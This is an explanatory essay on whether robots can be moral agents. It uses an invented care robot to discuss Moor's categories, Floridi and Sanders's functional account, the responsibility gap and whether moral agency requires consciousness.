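# Moral agency in robots and how their moral behaviour is tested

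## What it means to call a robot a moral agent

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does. Philosophers have mostly studied it in adult humans, but for several decades some have also asked whether a machine could have it. Engineers and psychologists have since joined them, in a field known as machine ethics or robot ethics, among other names. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes robots as physical machines that sense their surroundings and exert force on them, for example with a gripper or a turning wheel. Self-driving cars are robots on this definition, and very few robots look like people.

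In an invented case, a care robot in an elderly woman's flat brings her a heart tablet at eight each morning. One morning she refuses it because the tablets make her dizzy. The robot can accept her refusal, try again later, argue with her, or alert her nurse. She may come to harm if it leaves her alone, but pressing her or reporting her overrides a decision that is arguably hers to make. The robot waits an hour, asks once more, and alerts the nurse when she refuses again.

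This robot raises three questions. The first is whether it is a moral agent. Did it alert the nurse for a moral reason, such as the risk to the patient, and would it deserve blame if the alert was a mistake? The second is whether people treat it as a moral agent. The patient may feel that it betrayed her, and her son may blame the robot, the manufacturer, or the nurse who relied on it. Psychologists can measure those reactions without knowing whether the robot is a moral agent. The third is whether the robot behaved well. Was waiting an hour and then alerting the nurse an acceptable way to handle the refusal, and would the robot do as well with the next patient?

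Whether something is a moral agent, whether it behaves well, and whether people blame it are separate questions. A nurse who bullies a patient into swallowing a tablet is a moral agent who behaves badly. A pill dispenser that chimes on time does some good, but nobody considers it a moral agent, even if a patient gets angry at it. An experiment in which patients blamed a care robot would not show whether the robot deserved the blame.

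*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) divides the subject into the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro argues for addressing all three together, because a robot is part of a larger system of people and technology. In the care robot's case, the designers' ethics matter because somebody chose the one-hour wait, or chose the training data that produced it.

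### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent can act, not merely behave, but how much this requires is disputed. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that on some minimal views any goal-directed behaviour is enough, so bacteria count as agents, as do simple computer programs that learn by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The kind of agency that matters for morality requires more, and philosophers usually explain it through intentional action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. For example, a patient acts intentionally when she pushes a tablet away because she believes it makes her dizzy and she wants a clear head. If her hand trembles and knocks over a glass, the movement is not an intentional action because it merely happens to her.

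On the standard view, agency requires mental states. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts this with a non-standard view, on which agency doesn't require mental states but comes in degrees, depending on how a system interacts with its environment, how independently it operates and how well it adapts. The functional account of moral agency, on which behaving or functioning in the right ways is enough, developed from the non-standard view.

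A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Semler points out that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness.

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because its parents can wrong it by neglecting it but it cannot do wrong. Conversely, if only beings with feelings can be wronged, a robot that acted for moral reasons but felt nothing would be a moral agent but not a moral patient. Whether such a robot could exist depends partly on whether moral agency requires consciousness, which philosophers dispute.

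The law has a similar pair of categories, which are easily confused with the moral ones. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by one's own actions. Newborns have legal personhood but less legal agency than adults. Corporations have both, since they own property, sign contracts and sue in their own names, yet philosophers still disagree about whether a corporation is a moral agent. A legislature could therefore give the care robot some legal standing even if no one had shown that it is a moral agent.

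Even philosophers who write only about humans have used "moral agent" in several ways. Semler compares three accounts. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties, are accountable and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines them as those who can act "effectively and competently in moral matters". Nomy Arpaly does not define the term; her theory concerns how much praise or blame a person deserves for a particular act. These ideas usually go together in a healthy adult, so it seldom matters which one a writer has in mind, but it matters a good deal when the subject is a machine. A care robot that handled refusals better than most nurses would be competent in something like Watson's sense, but it might still make no sense to say that it had neglected a duty or ought to feel ashamed.

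Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". Roughly, it can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. "Moral agent" has this stringent sense here unless a looser one is specified. If the care robot alerted the nurse at half past nine only because the clock had reached that time, that would not make it a moral agent, even if half past nine was exactly the right time to call.

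Engineers often use the related phrase "artificial moral agent" more loosely. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 literature review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, cites a definition that covers any software or robot "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". A well-made pill dispenser nearly meets this definition. But the review also says that a moral agent must be accountable for its actions and deserve praise or blame for them, which rules out the dispenser. People who disagree about whether artificial moral agents exist may therefore be using different definitions.

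### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made the best-known attempt to sort out the looser senses of "moral agent". His *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) distinguishes four kinds of "ethical agent", and the care robot could be built as any of the first three.

An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A care robot of this kind only plays a chime at eight o'clock. It does good if the chime helps the patient remember her tablet more often, and harm if its clock drifts and she takes the tablet twice.

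An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Cash machines check that the customer has the funds and often cap daily withdrawals, and aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near. A care robot of this kind would lock its tray after one dose and call the nurse after two missed doses. If the patient refused a dose, the robot would not weigh the options, because its designers had already decided how it should respond. Moor adds that machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus sets up a computer to send spam.

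An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what it should do, and resolve conflicts between principles. Susan and Michael Anderson programmed Nao, a real toddler-sized humanoid robot, to do almost the same job as the invented one by reminding patients to take their medicine. In Scientific American, they presented it as a first demonstration of a robot able to make ethical decisions of this sort. According to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, their program uses three prima facie duties: to minimise harm, to maximise good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The Andersons supplied a few clear cases, and a computer derived from them a general principle for trading off the duties that could also cover unfamiliar cases.

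Moral Machines' *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), a blog post, describes how the robot applies the principle. The robot uses information about the medicine, including how long its benefit takes to wear off, to calculate how far each of the three duties is satisfied or violated, and it updates those levels as time passes. It reminds the patient once the principle, applied to those levels, ranks reminding above not reminding. It notifies an overseer, such as a doctor, only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The robot would therefore call the doctor soon after a patient refused a heart drug, but would leave her alone for a long time if she refused a vitamin.

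A robot's moral decisions can also be based on consequences rather than duties. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the outcome of each available action. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The Andersons' robot suggests that duties can at least be turned into numbers when the task is narrow enough.

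A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and has the features we normally attribute to people: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human. A care robot that was a full ethical agent would understand what it meant to the patient to lose her clear head, could have freely chosen to leave her alone, and would deserve her blame if it called the nurse out of spite. Moor thought such robots were unlikely in the foreseeable future, if they were possible at all, and recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents.

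Moor allows that one machine can belong to several of these categories and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. For example, the care robot that rings after two missed doses could gain a rule for dizziness, another for vitamins and then a hundred more, but no single rule would make it an explicit agent.

Moor's description of explicit agents also contains some tension. He says they act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which sounds like acting for moral reasons. But he also says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and that we can understand such a machine by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, without supposing that it does. A machine that only acts as if it had principles is not clearly a moral agent in Semler's sense. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright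 Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. If so, the first three categories describe real differences between machines but have a misleading name.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor also separates whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether we should let it, a distinction that applies to every version of the care robot. A robot might choose someone's next meal very well, and she might still reasonably prefer to choose for herself. The same could be true of decisions about the heart tablet.

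### How present-day robots are controlled

Programmers have traditionally controlled robots with rules they write by hand. Müller observes that typical industrial robots follow completely defined scripts, with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning. A scripted care robot would contain a line such as "if the tablet is still in the tray at 9:30, call the nurse". Anyone can read that line and ask the person who wrote it to defend it. Most robots still either run pre-set programs or have a human operator steering them remotely, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a Google DeepMind announcement (Parada, 2026).

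A newer method is to train a policy, which is a mapping from what the robot senses to what it does next. A learning algorithm derives this mapping from examples, so engineers do not write it out. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. Parada describes a humanoid robot that is told to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, then walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the right place. Google DeepMind's smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. After this release, the company released another model of the same type in November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable. A robot with a trained policy can carry a tablet to a patient's bedside, but the policy contains no readable rule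 about what to do if the patient says no.

In the most recent systems, a language model, an AI model trained on text to produce text, can make that decision. Many humanoid robots now combine one model that makes a high-level plan with another that turns the plan into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, observes the room, works out the steps of a task, passes the movements to the vision-language-action model and checks whether each step succeeded. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the company built the planner on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and gave it additional training data on physical reasoning. The company also introduced a test of whether the planner refuses unsafe requests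 to use its tools and whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain.

Some of these systems can also explain their decisions. Francis (2025), in *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5*, reports that an earlier Gemini Robotics model can do so because it generates reasoning steps before it acts.

If a planner of this kind ran the care robot and the patient said that the tablets made her dizzy, the planner would receive her words along with the camera image. It could reply to her, offer to ask the doctor about a different dose, or alert the nurse with a written explanation, without anyone having written a rule about dizziness. For now this remains hypothetical, at least with Google DeepMind's model, because the company tells users in the model card not to use it for safety-critical work such as healthcare.

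Still, these systems have made an old philosophical question practical. In 2007 Moor called explicit ethical robots futuristic and thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense. Because people disagree about ethics, he expected the best evidence of a robot's competence to come from asking it to justify its decisions and judging whether its justifications were as good as those of a good human decision-maker. Language models now respond to situations their developers never anticipated, and they will justify almost anything on request. Reiter and colleagues name these models as a main reason to ask how much power people are willing to delegate to machines.

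It is much less clear that Moor's test still works for such a machine. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may give an excellent justification for calling the nurse even if the reasons it gives had no influence on the call. Researchers who test language models distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The nurse cannot easily tell from the care robot's explanation which of the two it reflects, but she still has to decide what to do about the patient.

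## Moral agency defined by what a system does

On the functional account of moral agency, the care robot only has to behave in the right ways, so the nurse doesn't need to know whether its explanation had anything to do with its decision to call her. The best-known version of this view is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which describes a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

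Floridi and Sanders thought that moral philosophy had become unbalanced. Philosophers had come to count animals and the natural environment as moral patients, but they still counted only humans and a few organisations made up of people as moral agents. Meanwhile, teams were building software from components written by other people, and when the software did harm, it was often hard to identify who was to blame. Floridi and Sanders wanted to be able to call the software the source of the harm without first settling whether it had a mind.

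### Levels of abstraction

Their main tool is the level of abstraction, a finite, non-empty set of observables that determines what a description can contain. An observable is a variable together with a statement of what it represents, such as the number of tablets in a tray. For the care robot, the patient's level might include what the robot says and when it comes to her bed. The nurse's level adds the record of past alerts, and an engineer's adds the code.

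According to Floridi and Sanders, we can't say whether something is an agent until we choose a level of abstraction. They take Alan Turing as a precedent, because he asked what a machine would have to do in a fixed setting, a typed conversation, instead of defining intelligence in general. They deny that depending on a chosen level makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels serve a given purpose better than others, and people who share a level can still be right or wrong about what they observe. Their separate paper on the method, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), applies it to subjects as distant as quantum observation.

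At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that has an effect on its surroundings, so a person is no different from an earthquake. To exclude earthquakes, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without the change being a direct response to its environment.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next.

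The care robot is interactive because the patient's refusal changes what it does next. It is autonomous if it moves by itself from waiting to asking again, which is much less than we mean by a patient's autonomy. It is adaptable if it learns that she usually accepts the tablet with her ten o'clock tea and starts waiting until then. A scripted robot that calls the nurse whenever there is a tablet in the tray at 9:30 never changes its rules, so it isn't an agent.

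Adaptability depends heavily on the level of abstraction, as Floridi and Sanders show with MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move MENACE made, and after a draw or a win adds more beads for those moves. Eventually MENACE stops losing. Someone who watches a single game sees an interactive and autonomous machine but no sign of learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees one fixed rule applied to a changing stock of beads, so at that level MENACE isn't adaptable and therefore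 isn't an agent.

The same would apply to a care robot that ran on a language model and kept notes on each patient. The patient's son would see a robot getting to know his mother, while the engineer would see a fixed model and a growing file of notes. Floridi and Sanders prefer to judge most modern software at the son's level, because its users cannot inspect the code.

Oddly, a manufacturer could then end its robot's agency, at least for some people, by publishing the code. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter that criticises the three criteria, describes moral agents on this account as essentially systems viewed through a particular level. A defender can answer that humans face the same difficulty, since an observer at a low enough level sees only the mechanical operations of a human body. That reply is fair, but it means that whether something counts as a moral agent depends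 mostly on the level chosen. Access to the code seems a poor basis for choosing a level if the question is a moral one.

### Morally qualifiable actions and the threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions.

Floridi and Sanders defend the definition with a thought experiment. A viewer watches two agents, H and W, on a hospital's security camera. Both take in information about a patient, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is a human and the other is a machine, but the viewer cannot tell which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the viewer accepts the human as a moral agent, she has to accept the machine as well.

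An obvious objection is that the camera cannot show intentions, which are what distinguish the agents it records, so it cannot show that intentions don't matter. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to another person's mental states either, and that intentions become relevant later, when we ask who is morally responsible. They treat freedom similarly, requiring only that the machine could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

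The thought experiment shows that we judge humans and machines on the same kind of evidence, but not that the evidence is all we care about. If the viewer learned that H was the human, she would want to know whether H had misread the chart or had wanted the patient dead, and her opinion of H would depend on the answer.

Floridi and Sanders then define good and bad behaviour with a threshold function, which calculates a value from the observables. For a spam filter, this value could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. People agree in advance on a tolerance. The agent is morally good if the value never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if any of its actions pushes the value above it.

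The care robot needs a slightly longer formula. Suppose that a hospital scores each refusal as

T = 3h + 2r

where h is the number of hours before the robot reports the refusal and r is the number of times it asks the patient again. The first term stands for the medical risk of delay and the second for pestering her. The hospital sets the tolerance at 6. The patient refuses her tablet at eight and keeps refusing.

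| What the robot does | h | r | T | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits an hour, asks once, alerts the nurse at nine | 1 | 1 | 5 | Good |
| Waits two hours, asks once, alerts the nurse at ten | 2 | 1 | 8 | Evil |
| Asks every fifteen minutes, alerts the nurse at nine | 1 | 4 | 11 | Evil |
| Alerts the nurse at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Good |

The last row looks wrong because the robot gets the best possible score for reporting a competent adult the moment she declines a tablet. The hospital can repair the formula by adding seven points whenever the robot calls the nurse without asking the patient a second time, but the theory doesn't require this change. It doesn't require a tolerance of 6 either. If the tolerance were 4, the robot that waits an hour would count as evil for the same behaviour. Floridi and Sanders accept that people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The function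 therefore lets people record a moral view precisely and check a machine against it, but they have to get that view from somewhere else.

The robot also doesn't need to calculate T. The Andersons' robot calculates how well each option satisfies its duties, but another robot could stay below the hospital's threshold for years without representing anything about morality.

### Accountability without responsibility

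On this account, an agent is morally accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act can be judged morally good or bad. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders give the example of search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives and so are sources of moral good. But the dogs are playing a game, and nobody thinks they are morally responsible for the rescue. Floridi and Sanders also discuss Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying hard not to. He is still the source of the killing, although he is not to blame for it.

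The care robot would therefore be accountable but not responsible if it waited too long and the patient fell ill. Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to mean only that the harm came from the robot. The word is misleading because in ordinary English it suggests someone who can be called on to explain and make amends. A moral agent in their sense need not act for moral reasons or be open to blame, so it need not be a moral agent in the stringent sense.

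### Sullins's three conditions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this view but sets stricter conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must be something we can explain only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins counts a robot that meets all three conditions as a moral agent, even if it is not a person.

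Sullins uses "autonomous" as engineers do, to mean that nobody else directly controls the machine. The Mars rovers fail this condition because human operators make the major decisions. The robot's intentions need only be apparent. Its behaviour has to be complex enough, and seem deliberate enough, that we have to describe it in the everyday vocabulary of intentions. Sullins treats responsibility the same way, imagining a robot caregiver whose behaviour makes sense only if we assume it believes it has a duty to look after its patients. The belief may be only apparent, and the robot may have no claim to consciousness. He adds that no such machine was yet available.

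The two accounts classify machines differently. A spam filter that learns its owner's preferences is a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders because it is adaptable and can do harm by losing an important message. It is not one for Sullins, because we can explain what it does without crediting it with a sense of duty. A robot nurse that never changed its own rules could meet Sullins's conditions but not Floridi and Sanders's requirement that an agent be adaptable.

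They also disagree about responsibility. Floridi and Sanders leave it out of their definition of a moral agent, while Sullins requires the appearance of it and concludes that robots that meet all his conditions will have moral rights as well as responsibilities. This conclusion is much bolder than theirs, and it's not clear that his argument supports it. If a robot only appears to believe that it has duties, talking about duties may help us predict its behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the robot has any. The appearance is also easier to produce now that language models can talk fluently about their duty of care, so a present-day version of Sullins's test would have to give much more weight to what a robot does than to what it says.

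### Does the account admit too much?

The spam filter is a problem for Floridi and Sanders, and their own treatment of MENACE makes it worse. They imagine a company selling a computer game with something like MENACE as the opponent. If the software kept losing after it had time to learn, players would beat it too easily and the game might fail in the market, so on their account the software would be behaving unethically. Many people would take this as a sign that the definition is wrong.

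Floridi and Sanders reply that the main drawback of their view is that it enlarges the class of moral agents, but that the view is worth accepting anyway. Calling the filter a moral agent doesn't commit anyone to scolding it. They add that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level of abstraction and so are not open to moral accusation. They also argue that their critics wrongly assume moral evaluation is always about responsibility. Parents correct small children long before they hold them responsible for anything.

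The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because parents correct a toddler partly so that she will grow into someone who can be responsible, and nobody corrects a spam filter for that reason. We do need to find the sources of harm and fix them, but we already do this with faulty brakes without calling the brakes moral agents. Adaptive software differs in that its behaviour may have changed since anyone last checked it, so whoever repairs it has to find out what it has learned. This is a good reason to pay special attention to such software, but a weaker reason to call it a moral agent, the term we use for a nurse.

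### Whose intentions are they?

In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson raised a different objection. She argued that computer systems have no intentions of their own, so they can be part of a moral action without being moral agents. She accepted that they are more than neutral tools and have a kind of intentionality, because they are directed at particular tasks. But this intentionality, she argued, comes from the people who design and use them.

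Selmer Bringsjord illustrated a closely related argument with a robot called PERI. As Sullins describes it in a later version of his essay, PERI holds a globe and either keeps holding it, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. A program written by people determines which it does. The programmers could make PERI surprise them by adding a random element, but PERI still would not have chosen the outcome, because chance would have determined it.

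Sullins replies that if being shaped by something else ruled out moral agency, humans would not be moral agents either. Our beliefs and desires come from our culture, education and brain chemistry, none of which we chose.

This is a good answer to the claim that a machine's origin disqualifies it. It doesn't fully answer Johnson, because her point is also about what the machine has now. A nurse whose parents brought her up to be kind still forms her own intention when she sits down with a frightened patient. Whether a robot does the same depends on whether an internal state that functions as an intention is an intention, which is what the functional and standard accounts disagree about.

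Robots with trained policies make Johnson's position harder to apply. If an engineer writes "wait one hour", the wait expresses the engineer's intention, but if it emerged from training on thousands of examples, perhaps nobody intended it or even knew about it. Johnson could reply that the company still intended to build a machine that would settle such details itself. Even if no person intended the wait, it wouldn't follow that the robot did. For example, when a patient's trembling hand knocks over a glass, nobody intended that, but the hand is still not an agent.

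### The responsibility gap

A third objection is that even if a robot is the source of a harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible for it. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may not be to blame, since they built a machine whose choices they could not predict. It also seems unfair to blame the commanding officer for a decision that the officer did not control. Sparrow argued that we can hold the machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can't punish something that cannot suffer. This leaves a responsibility gap, a serious wrong for which nobody can properly answer. Sparrow thought that war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

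Floridi and Sanders do list sanctions for a harmful program. People could monitor and modify it, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without a backup. But they compare this with building higher banks to stop a river from flooding, which nobody regards as punishing the river. So they largely concede Sparrow's point. Their proposal may prevent further harm, but it leaves existing victims with nobody to hold to account.

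The disagreement is partly about two senses of "responsibility", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes. One concerns who was at fault and who should be punished for something that has already happened, and the other concerns what duties someone has from now on. Sparrow was asking about the first, while modifying the robot helps with the second.

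In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) tries to close the gap by lowering the standard for responsibility. In one example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knew that breaking promises is wrong, but his friend's resentment stings, and he behaves better next time. Gogoshin concludes that blame mostly trains people to follow moral rules and does little to make them act for moral reasons. If our practices require only that people follow the rules, a robot that reliably does so is a morally responsible agent. Gogoshin does not claim that this would give the robot the rights that people may have because they are sentient.

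Other philosophers have looked for a middle position. Gogoshin reports that Daniel Tigard divides responsibility into several kinds, so a machine might qualify for one but not another. For example, the care robot might be answerable for its judgements but lack the regard for others that another kind of responsibility requires.

Gogoshin's argument works better for robots that behave well than for robots that don't. Blame improves the man at the bar because he minds what his friend thinks of him. If the care robot abandons a patient, her anger has nothing to work on. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make this responsiveness to penalty central. Officials follow rules that they may dislike partly because they value their jobs, their rank and their freedom, and public institutions rely on this to keep them in line. Something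 that no penalty can touch cannot take an official's place in a chain of responsibility, however well it performs. (Whether this also requires consciousness is a separate dispute, and so is the matter of whom people in fact blame.)

The gap is also narrower than it seems. An officer who sends out a weapon that nobody can predict has made a decision, and so has the company that sold it. Sullins similarly compares robots in police work and warfare that fall short of full moral agency to guard dogs, for which most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who decide to own and use them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. If the designer chose to release a program that could rewrite itself, its autonomy seems a poor reason to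 excuse them.

### Asking which roles machines should have

By 2020, according to Gogoshin's summary of their paper, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe had found the standard and functional accounts full of conceptual confusion and impossible to reconcile. They proposed that philosophers stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask instead which machines should become part of society, and to what extent. Brey (2014) had already moved in this direction with structural ethics, which gives technological artefacts important moral roles without calling them moral agents.

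Defining moral agency by what a system does is a great improvement for a hospital, because it can then ask whether its care robot should remind patients, decide when to call a nurse, or ever withhold a tablet. The evidence on these questions concerns error rates, patients' wishes and the staff's ability to step in. People who disagree about what agency is can still agree about much of this evidence.

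However, some of the old dispute about moral agency returns when the hospital assigns roles. A role such as ward manager may require someone who can answer for decisions and suffer consequences for bad ones. Before giving a robot that role, the hospital needs to know whether a robot can do those things, which is a large part of what the dispute was about. The proposal also doesn't settle whether we could wrong a robot through the role we give it. Behdadi and Munthe's approach lets us postpone these questions for robots in modest roles, which for now means most of the robots that anyone wants to use.

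A related dispute concerns whether to build machines that reason about ethics at all. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building them are unconvincing. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan take van Wynsberghe and Robbins's focus on safety to imply that we should build only what Moor called implicit ethical agents, whose designers have already decided how they will respond. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree on a good deal, especially within a single field such as medicine, which has widely accepted principles. Another worry is that it would be wrong to keep moral machines as servants. Formosa and Ryan answer that this does not apply to simple machines with narrow moral abilities, and that most robots can be built without any moral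 abilities. They think the case for developing moral machines responsibly is strong, but they also want to replace blanket verdicts with questions about which machines to build, in which contexts, and for what purposes. This is close to Behdadi and Munthe's question, and it seems the right one for the care robot, because a locked tray is safe but can't distinguish a dizzy patient from a forgetful one.

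*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, a recent paper by Aijaz, lists five grounds on which people could challenge a bad decision by a machine in such a role. The care robot's patient could object on ethical grounds that the robot violated a duty to her, or on epistemological grounds that it relied on false or missing information, such as an out-of-date prescription. She could also object that it didn't adequately explain its decision or, on empirical grounds, that its reasoning looked sound but led to an outcome nobody intended. The fifth ground, which Aijaz calls evaluative and considers the most important, is that people had no way to give the robot feedback, intervene or override it.

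The patient can make any of these challenges without proving whether the robot is a moral agent in the stringent sense. However, the framework came from philosophical argument and discussion with experts, and it is not yet known how well it would work on a ward. Aijaz points out that challenges usually come after a product is in use, that a complaint gets more attention once a whole community is affected, and that the legal routes are unclear. Even a successful challenge may do little for a patient who has already missed her heart tablet.

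Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because an organisation has put an AI system of disputed moral status among its staff. They argue that AI does not make ethics sinks inevitable, since people create them through decisions about the technology and the organisation around it, and can be held responsible for those decisions. Under their framework for public bodies, the organisation must maintain clear and just lines of human accountability, the people who work with the system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly, and the system must not weaken the organisation's legitimacy or its long-term stewardship of the public good.

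The last requirement rules out some systems that work well. Schmitz and Bryson draw on research suggesting that public services benefit from having staff with different moral outlooks, who correct one another and sometimes question instructions or blow the whistle. If one system takes over many of their decisions, that variety may disappear even if each decision is defensible. The same could happen in a chain of care homes if every robot waits an hour before calling for help, because there would no longer be a nurse who calls after ten minutes when a patient looks pale.

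In the care robot's case, the framework would require the hospital to name the person who approved the one-hour wait and to give the nurse a record she can check. If the wait turned out to be too long, the patient's family would need a person who was accountable in the ordinary sense, and the framework would give them someone to confront. Floridi and Sanders could still call the robot accountable, in their sense, for what happened to the patient.

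## Whether acting for moral reasons requires consciousness

Floridi and Sanders could call the care robot a moral agent because their definition doesn't require a mind. Many philosophers think only a conscious being could be a moral agent in the stringent sense. On their view, the robot might handle every refusal perfectly and still not be a moral agent, because it doesn't know what it is like to feel dizzy, or to feel anything else.

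They mean phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be in a given state. Semler contrasts this with access consciousness, which a mental state has if its contents are available for memory and reasoning. The care robot has something like access consciousness of the patient's complaint if it can store the word "dizzy", connect it with the tablet and mention it to the nurse. It is phenomenally conscious only if it experiences something as it does so. Sentience is often defined more narrowly, as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness, so she disagrees with other philosophers only about experience.

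Their argument against robots has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A moral agent must have certain capacities, such as acting intentionally, responding to moral reasons and understanding why an act is wrong.
2. Nothing can have all of these capacities without phenomenal consciousness.
3. Robots are not phenomenally conscious.
4. Therefore, robots are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Floridi and Sanders reject the first. Few people reject the third for present-day robots, although nobody can prove it. Véliz (2021) admits in *Moral zombies* that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe that algorithms are sentient. The third premise could become false if somebody builds a conscious robot. Semler attacks the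 second premise.

### Arguments that moral agents must be conscious

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), describes two capacities that philosophers generally consider necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which someone lacks if a drug has made them uncontrollably angry. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which he divides into four abilities. A moral agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as not intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it, notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, the care robot would need to see that giving a patient ten tablets at once falls under the principle against harm.

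Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks all of them presuppose it. In summarising his argument, he reasons that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. That is a reason not to praise or punish a robot that feels nothing, but it is less clear why such a robot couldn't recognise a harm or apply a principle to it.

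In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because it is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules could capture it. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, explains that designers program robots with step-by-step instructions, so a robot could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could write moral judgement down in full. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. For example, if a care home adopted the rule "call the nurse after two refusals", applying it mechanically would mean calling the nurse when a patient refused her tea twice because it was too hot to drink.

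The blog post objects that machines can learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. This objection was fair in 2015 and is stronger now that engineers train robots' policies instead of writing them. One possible reply comes from Véliz, who also thinks that morality can't be codified. She thinks that an algorithm can only pursue a proxy for what matters, and this could apply to trained machines as well. For example, an algorithm that avoids making people cry would go wrong when it had to vaccinate a child. But people also learn morality partly from proxies, such as their parents' approval, and some of them get beyond these. In any case, Semler points out that if the trouble is codifiability, the problem is with how people program machines and not with consciousness. Purves and his colleagues left open whether moral judgement requires phenomenal consciousness, practical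 wisdom or something else.

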